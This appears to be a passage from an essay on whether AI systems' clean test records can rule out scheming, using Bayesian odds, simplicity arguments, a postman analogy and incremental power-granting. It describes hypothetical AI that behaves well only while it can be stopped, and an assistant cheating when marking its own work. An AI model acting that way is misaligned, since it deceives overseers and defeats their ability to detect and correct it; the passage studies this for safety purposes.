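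By Bayes' rule, a test changes the odds between two interpretations only if they give its result different probabilities. If both make the assistant's good behaviour equally likely, someone who started out thinking that the dangerous interpretation had one chance in a thousand should still think so after any number of good results, and someone who started at one in five should stay at one in five. This is why Belrose and Pope and their critics argue about how likely training is to produce a schemer in the first place, since good behaviour in tests that a schemer would pass can't settle that question.

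A system's clean record gives only limited reassurance, because innocent and sinister interpretations of the system may both predict it. But we can always invent a sinister interpretation that fits the facts, just as we can find a goal to fit any behaviour, so the fit is evidence for that interpretation only if the innocent one fits less well. For example, a postman who has delivered letters for twenty years may be waiting for one particular letter to steal. This fits his record, but nobody suspects him, because adding the planned theft makes the description longer and explains nothing.

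Unlike the postman's secret plan, though, scheming is not arbitrary. "Behave well while others can stop you" is a short rule that many people follow, such as employees on probation. Adding it to a description takes only a few more words. If each extra bit halves the odds, ten bits bring them down to about one in a thousand, which is close to Belrose and Pope's figure. But the number of bits that matters depends on how hard it is for training to produce such a rule in a network, and nobody knows that well enough to say whether the number is closer to three or thirty.

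Indeterminacy makes less difference here than one might expect. A person deciding whether to let an assistant mark its own work needs to know how likely it is to cheat, but not whether it really wants to do good work or to get good marks. Likewise, a friend who had heard both interpretations of Ella could decide to stay with her that evening without knowing which was right.

Developers can look for the difference between interpretations by gradually giving a system more power and watching what it does. This works if differences in behavior appear gradually, so that an assistant that wants good marks starts to cheat in small ways when it first gets the chance. It would not reveal a system that waits to misbehave until nobody can stop it, because that system would behave well at every earlier step.
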